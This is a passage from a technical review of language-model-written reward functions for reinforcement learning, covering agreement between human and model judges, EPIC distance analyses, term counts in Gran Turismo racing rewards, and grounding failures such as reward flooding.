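People's judgements agreed well with the benchmark's scores on the robot arm tasks, where anyone can see whether a drawer is open. The low correlations on the care and humanoid tasks seem to have opposite causes. People's judgements of the care tasks were more generous than the benchmark's scores, because the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, and the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place. On the humanoid tasks, people's judgements were rightly much harsher than the benchmark's scores.

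The benchmark's reward for walking multiplies scores for upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low effort. None of these factors requires the humanoid to take steps or face forwards, so the policies described earlier could flail about, or hop while facing backwards, and still score well. People gave humanoid clips the lowest possible naturalness rating in 70 of 73 cases, and they were highly confident every time.

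The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion, based on only 24 clips that both rated, and at 0.54 for naturalness, based on only 17. Each rater also rated a few clips twice, and these repeated naturalness ratings correlated at 0.71, so the raters agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other. They may consistently differ in what they consider natural, but the sample is too small to establish this.

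The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 rate completion and measured how far each rating was from the benchmark score. People were off by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was low-scoring, middling or high-scoring. The model did about as well as people on low-scoring policies and slightly better on middling ones, but its average error on high-scoring policies was about 0.42.

The benchmark can count a reasonable judgement as an error, for example when a judge refuses to call backward hopping "walking". But the human raters faced the same problem, and their error did not grow for better policies. The model therefore probably did have more trouble with good policies. If so, model judges become less reliable in the later rounds of a search, when the remaining candidates are all fairly good and harder to tell apart.

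### Biased judges and judges who can't see

The arm that scratched a patient's itch shows two ways to misjudge behaviour. Someone watching the video can't see that it pressed with more than three kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reference reward includes terms for contact force but gives them too little weight, so the policy still scored well on it. The policy did poorly on a separate reward in the same environment that is meant to reflect human preferences.

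Both faults look the same because the wrong policy wins in either case. Supplying the missing fact, here the force readings, and asking the judge again can tell them apart, as it does with collisions that people overlook.

Ma and colleagues found that adding game data to the video raised their model judge's agreement with people by 11 points, so much of its trouble with video alone came from failing to pick up facts. By contrast, Tu and colleagues found that a model that had the coordinates still did little better than guessing.

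| Problem | Example | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The video can't show the quantity | Force on the patient's arm | Force readings | A closer camera or more viewers |
| The camera hides the outcome | Whether the tool touches the patient | A better view or contact data | Asking the same judge again |
| The model misses what the video shows | Conduct in a race | Data from the game | More opinions from the same model |
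| The judge gives the facts the wrong weight | The reference reward for scratching | A person who checks the criteria | More data about the same behaviour |

Whoever selects the variables in the state data influences the judge's criteria. A judge that receives speed but not force will tend to reward speed. Jian and colleagues found it hard to choose how many variables to include, since too many can confuse the model and too few give it too little to reason from. ERA-U, the RDA variant that did well in the simulated experiments, also gives its judge state data, but the researchers changed several other things too, so its success doesn't show how much the data helped.

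Asking the same model several times can only average out its random errors. Repeated judging was one of the 26 design choices that had no clear benefit in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*.

Human checks can find problems that nobody thought to measure. While preparing their study, the Edinburgh and Anthropic researchers discovered that a model judge had been scoring clips in which the camera hid the outcome. They noticed this only because people looked at the clips, and they then rendered the clips again from better angles. They also found wrong task descriptions, which more careful judging could not have fixed.

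But a person who checks a model's choices by watching the same video won't see the hidden force either. A useful check therefore needs better evidence than the model had, or at least different evidence. For the scratching arm, a graph of contact force beside the video would probably be enough.

It's also unclear which judgements people should check. The rating study gives no reason to review only the least confident ones. People's low-confidence ratings were off by 0.27 on average, their medium-confidence ratings by 0.32 and their high-confidence ratings by 0.19, though these differences are uncertain. Since the model's errors were largest on high-scoring policies, it may be better to have people compare the last few candidates themselves.

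## Analyses of the reward code that language models write

Because reward code is readable, researchers can ask where each term came from. A term may restate the task description, follow a hint elsewhere in the prompt, be something language models usually write for that kind of task, or have appeared only after a judge's feedback. Researchers have looked for these origins by comparing generated rewards with the benchmark's own reward, an expert's reward and one another.

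### What the prompt makes available

Reward code can use only quantities that the environment provides, and the prompt in *ICPL* forbids the language model from introducing new variables. For example, the jumping humanoid's environment doesn't provide the height of the humanoid's feet, so no reward term could refer to it.

The language model never wrote a reward term for using both legs, although the environment's code lists the left and right legs separately. The model could have rewarded equal forces on both feet at take-off, or equal bending of both knees, so a lack of measurements can't explain the omission.

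Hazra and colleagues point out that reward design assumes the variables are known. For a real car, they suggest reading speed from the speedometer and distance from the odometer, and getting other quantities from a vision system. No standard instrument measures whether a passenger feels safe, so a reward for making passengers feel safe has to use a substitute such as smooth steering.

Whoever names and describes the variables also influences the code. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they carefully named and commented the game's variables before showing them to GPT-4o.

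Giving the reward function descriptions of events doesn't always improve results. In the grid worlds of Wang and colleagues, the reward function normally received short descriptions of what had just happened, as well as the agent's position and what it was carrying. The researchers removed the descriptions and reran the search five times per task. The success rate hardly changed on the key-and-door task (97% with the descriptions and 94% without), but it rose from 55% to 87% on the corridor task. The descriptions seem to have led the language model to write overly specific rules, while without them it relied more on the agent's position and carried items. Results on the corridor task varied so much between runs that the gain could be partly luck.

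Rewording the task can immediately change the criteria. Ma and colleagues asked their system for a car that races in reverse, and then for one that drifts as much as possible. The people who watched judged that one run was enough to produce each behaviour.

### Renaming variables to limit recall

Language models were probably trained on many of the published reward functions for well-known simulators. A model that recognises the simulator might reproduce one of them, and the search would get credit for somebody else's design. To limit this, Hazra and colleagues gave the variables unique names and left the simulator's name out of GPT-4's prompts.

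Renaming makes it harder for the model to continue a program from its training data, but it doesn't remove general knowledge. GPT-4 could still identify the task as driving, and its training data presumably included plenty about what good driving involves. REvolve depends on this general knowledge, so the researchers had no reason to hide what the task was. Running the same search with the original names would show how much recall contributes.

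*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* acknowledges that its models may have been trained on information about its tasks, because the benchmarks are public. Withholding the reference reward from the prompt doesn't help if the model learned it in training.

### Distance from the reference reward

If the language model learned the benchmark's criteria from feedback, its rewards should get closer to the reference reward with each round. The same paper tests this with the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance, which measures how much two reward functions differ.

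Comparing the text of two programs wouldn't work, since very different code can reward the same behaviour. EPIC compares the numbers the programs return, in three steps:

1. Collect many transitions, which are single steps from one situation to the next. The researchers sampled 1,024 from rollouts of policies that could do the task.
2. Remove potential shaping from both rewards, because it doesn't affect which policy is best.
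3. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards across the transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The second step works by subtracting averages. Let M(s) be the average reward for moving from situation s to a randomly drawn situation. Ignoring discounting, EPIC replaces the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

R + M(s′) − M(s).

Shaping adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. It also changes M(s′) by a constant minus Φ(s′), and M(s) by the same constant minus Φ(s). These changes cancel, so the shaped and unshaped rewards end up identical.

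The distance is 0 for rewards that correlate perfectly, about 0.7 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Doubling a whole reward function doesn't change the distance, but doubling the weight of a single term usually does.

The researchers measured the best reward of each round for Eureka, RDA, CARD and the Gran Turismo method, with ten runs per task.

| Tasks | Distance of generated rewards | Distance of random rewards |
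|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (10 robot arm tasks) | About 0.2, or 0.3 for the Gran Turismo method | 0.65 |
| MuJoCo (4 movement tasks) | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.74 |

A distance of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.92, so the generated rewards mostly agreed with the reference reward on the robot arm tasks. They did so from the first round, before the model had received any feedback.

Later rounds generally did not bring the generated rewards closer to the reference reward. On Meta-World, the average distance rose slightly for every method, by at most 0.06. It rose clearly in ten of the 40 combinations of method and task and fell clearly in one, and chance alone could easily produce one clear fall in 40 tests. On MuJoCo, the distance also rose for Eureka and RDA and did not change for the Gran Turismo method. It fell only for CARD, mostly on two tasks where CARD's first rewards had been little better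 than random.

Closeness to the reference reward didn't predict a good benchmark score either. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo. The searches found better policies without recovering the benchmark's own reward. This fits Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward to learn from can differ from the measure of success.

The first-round agreement is good evidence that the language model supplies most of the criteria on these tasks, but it doesn't show whether the model derived them or reproduced them from its training data. Reaching for an object, grasping it and moving it to the target are obvious things to reward, and the public Meta-World reward function also rewards them.

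The transitions came from competent policies, so a small distance is little evidence of how a reward scores bad behaviour. Two rewards could give similar scores to a normal grasp but very different scores to a robot that throws the object. These searches also used no human judges. People might change a reward in ways unrelated to the benchmark, and its distance from the reference reward would not show whether they wanted those changes.

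### The same terms in 200 racing rewards

In Gran Turismo, generated rewards can instead be compared with the one experts had already designed by hand for GT Sophy. Ma and colleagues sorted the terms of 200 generated rewards by kind, using 20 rewards from each of their ten runs with human comments. The last column of the table compares each kind of term with GPT-4o's instructions, which included the goal of winning races while obeying the rules and maintaining good sportsmanship.

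| Kind of term | Share of rewards | Basis in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100% | Implied by rules and sportsmanship |
| Staying within the track | 100% | The prompt defines going out of bounds |
| Making progress | 100% | Implied by winning |
| Driving smoothly | 91% | None |
| Overtaking cleanly | 59% | Implied by sportsmanship |
| Gaining places | 58.5% | Implied by winning |
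| Staying near the centre line | 55% | None |
| Crossing the finish line | 15.5% | Implied by winning |
| Closing the gap to the next car | 8.5% | Implied by winning |
| Not overtaking off the track | 3.5% | Implied by the rules |

Nothing in the instructions calls for smooth driving, so the smoothness terms must have come from the model's assumptions or the person's comments. The model's assumptions seem the more likely source. Each run had four rounds of five trained rewards, so 50 of the 200 rewards came from first rounds, before anyone had commented. Only 18 of the 200 lacked a smoothness term, so at least 32 of those 50 had one.

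The centre-line term looks like a grounding mistake. Ma and colleagues label this category "optimal path following", but racing drivers use the full width of the track to take corners faster. The model may have used the centre line as a substitute for the ideal line because the game provided that variable.

To see how much the rewards differed, the researchers calculated every reward on the same set of recorded races. They recorded policies from different stages of one training run to cover a range of skill, and started each car in tenth place so that it would meet other cars. They then correlated the generated rewards with GT Sophy's reward and with one of their own rewards that had produced a better agent than GT Sophy.

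They also adjusted the weights of each generated reward to maximize the correlation, because differences in weights can make similar terms harder to detect. After this tuning, the generated rewards had an average correlation of nearly 1.0 with the best generated reward. Tuning several weights will raise almost any correlation, but the correlation with GT Sophy's expert-designed reward stayed lower even though it also improved. GPT-4o therefore seems to have proposed much the same terms repeatedly, with the rewards differing mainly in their weights.

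The expert's reward covers the same broad categories, so the remaining difference probably lies in the formulas. Two rewards can both penalise collisions but reflect quite different ideas of sportsmanship. For example, one of GT Sophy's penalties applies only when its own car is judged to have caused the collision, and equals the square of the difference in velocity. A reward that penalises every contact equally treats a driver who gets hit the same as one who hits somebody.

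Agents whose rewards were more similar to the expert's finished only slightly better. The correlation between similarity and finishing position was −0.18, where a lower position is better.

The similarity of the terms helps explain why a person's comments did so much to keep agents within the limits on contact and time off the track. If the terms were nearly interchangeable after tuning, the comments probably worked mostly by changing the weights. The weights set how many places a car should give up to avoid a collision, so changing them alone can change the driving a great deal.

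Tuning a reward's weights to match a good reward doesn't always produce the same behaviour. The researchers took the final rewards from two poor runs, tuned their weights to match the best generated reward almost perfectly, and retrained the agents. Performance improved in one case; in the other, the car finished higher but collided more. Small differences between rewards may occur in rare but important moments, such as the half second before a collision.

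### What changed from round to round in ICPL

The EPIC analysis includes a conjecture that later rounds mostly adjust weights, but no count of the changes. *ICPL* prints enough code to count them for three runs: the running task with a simulated judge, and the running and jumping tasks each with a volunteer. Across the 13 steps from one round's chosen reward to the next, the model added a term in one step and never removed any.

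That one addition came in the last round of the run with the simulated judge. These formulas restate the code from the paper's appendix:

Round 1: R = 0.5 e^(v − 5) + 0.25 e^(−0.5|v − 5|) + 0.25 e^(−0.1A)

Round 5: R = 0.7 e^(v − 5) + 0.1 e^(−0.35|v − 5|) + 0.1 e^(−0.1A) + 0.1 e^(−(1 − u))

Here v is forward speed, A is the sum of the squared actions, and u is 1 when the humanoid is upright and 0 when it lies flat. Only the term for uprightness is new. The term for small actions, meant to encourage smooth movement, was there from the start.

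The new posture term matters less as the humanoid moves faster. When the humanoid stands still, it receives 0.1 for being upright and only 0.005 from the speed term. The speed term rises to 0.7 at a speed of 5 and to 14 at a speed of 8, where posture makes up less than 1% of the reward. The posture term may have helped the humanoid learn to stay on its feet early in training, but it would hardly discourage an ugly way of running fast.

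In the jumping run, no term in the code specifically rewards the bent legs or lowered upper body of the final jump. One of the four terms even discourages bent legs. It originally averaged the knee and ankle angles, so joints bent in opposite directions could cancel out. From the fifth round, it averaged the sizes of the angles instead, so any clear bend earned almost nothing from this term.

Changes to the divisors may explain why the humanoid still bent its legs. The term for upward movement changed from e^(u / 0.1) to e^(u / 0.03), where u is now the rise of the torso in one step. A rise of 0.03 earned 0.35 more than standing still under the first reward and 1.72 more under the last. Fast upward movement became worth far more than straight legs, and crouching first is a good way to move upward fast.

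Changing only the divisor in a term can also change the term's purpose. The contact-force term went from e^(−f / 10) to e^(−f / 0.5). At a total force of 5, the first version gives 0.61 and the second almost zero. The term began as a penalty for using too much force, but the new version gives a sizeable reward only when there is hardly any weight on either foot, which makes it closer to a reward for being in the air.

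Still, all feet are off the ground in mid-air during both a two-legged jump and a leg-lift jump, so this term doesn't distinguish between them. Retraining several times on the final reward would show how much of the volunteer's preference for two-legged jumps the code captures.

The prompts may be one reason the terms changed so little. ICPL's prompt suggests rescaling, rewriting or discarding terms, but doesn't mention adding any. The Gran Turismo prompt says to avoid new terms "unless absolutely necessary". Small changes make it easier to see what helped, but they also keep the search close to the model's first-round proposals.

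### When grounding fails

The most obvious failure is code that doesn't run. In the ICPL experiments, which used a GPT-4 model from 2023, Eureka often produced fewer working rewards on the harder tasks. Newer models still make such errors. In 20 runs on two grid-world tasks, Wang and colleagues had to reject 29 attempted revisions by DeepSeek V4 Pro before they got valid code. These failures waste time but can't affect the criteria, because no agent trains on the code.

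Code that runs but computes the wrong reward does more damage than code that fails to run. Wang and colleagues read rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from a basic prompt and found two recurring faults, but they don't report how often each occurred.

In the first kind of error, the language model misunderstood the environment. For instance, it confused the numbers that stand for the agent's seven actions, or used fields that didn't exist. A reward meant for picking up a key could then be given for a different action. Missing information seems to have caused most of these errors, because when the prompt listed every action and field, automatic checks found no invalid actions or invented fields in any of the rewards tested. These checks don't show whether a valid action is the right one to reward.

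The researchers call the second fault reward flooding. One reward function for the key-and-door task gave 0.02 for every step forward, so fifty steps added up to 1 point, the maximum the environment gives for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Rewarding forward movement was sensible because the agent had to cross a room, but the reward for each step was too large. More rarely, bonuses were too small to have any effect.

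Agents can do worse with a generated reward than with no added reward. The table shows how often agents succeeded, averaged over ten runs. "No added reward" means that the agent received only the environment's own reward for success.

| Task | No added reward | One generated reward | Revised rewards | Reward written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| Key off a corridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
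| Key, door and box | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| Gap in a lava barrier | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| Four rooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

Generated rewards helped on the three tasks with a clear sequence of steps, where an agent acting at random rarely reaches the goal. On the other two tasks, they lowered the success rate, and human-written rewards didn't raise it either. Extra reward terms can distract an agent that would have learned more from the environment's own reward.

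The three backwards penalties in ICPL's run with a volunteer were harder to notice, because they were nearly always zero. If the forces on the 21 joints add up to 5, the last version of the force penalty contains e^(−5 / 0.25), which is about two billionths. The training record given to the model showed that these terms were having no effect, and over four rounds the model kept changing their divisors and weights. According to comments in the code, some of these changes were attempts to make the terms effective. If they had worked, the humanoid would have lost reward for moving gently.

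Wrong feedback can also lead the model to remove useful reward terms. Wang and colleagues had a program warn the model of "reward hacking" whenever an agent averaged more than 0.5 in reward but succeeded less than 20% of the time. This rule makes sense for finding a key, but they also used it on two running tasks that don't define success. The recorded success rate on these tasks was therefore always zero, while rewards on one of them were around 2,000. The warning appeared in every round, and the model responded by removing terms that had been helping.

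Replacing the rule with one that checks whether the agent's reward is rising or falling stopped the false warnings. Average scores on one of the tasks rose from 2,040 to 2,215, but runs varied by several hundred points, so the difference may be chance. The original rule sometimes did harm even in the grid worlds. In a small test with three runs per version, success on the corridor task was 71% with the rule and 100% without it. The language model could not check the warnings against the agent's behaviour, so it revised the code to fix a problem that wasn't there.
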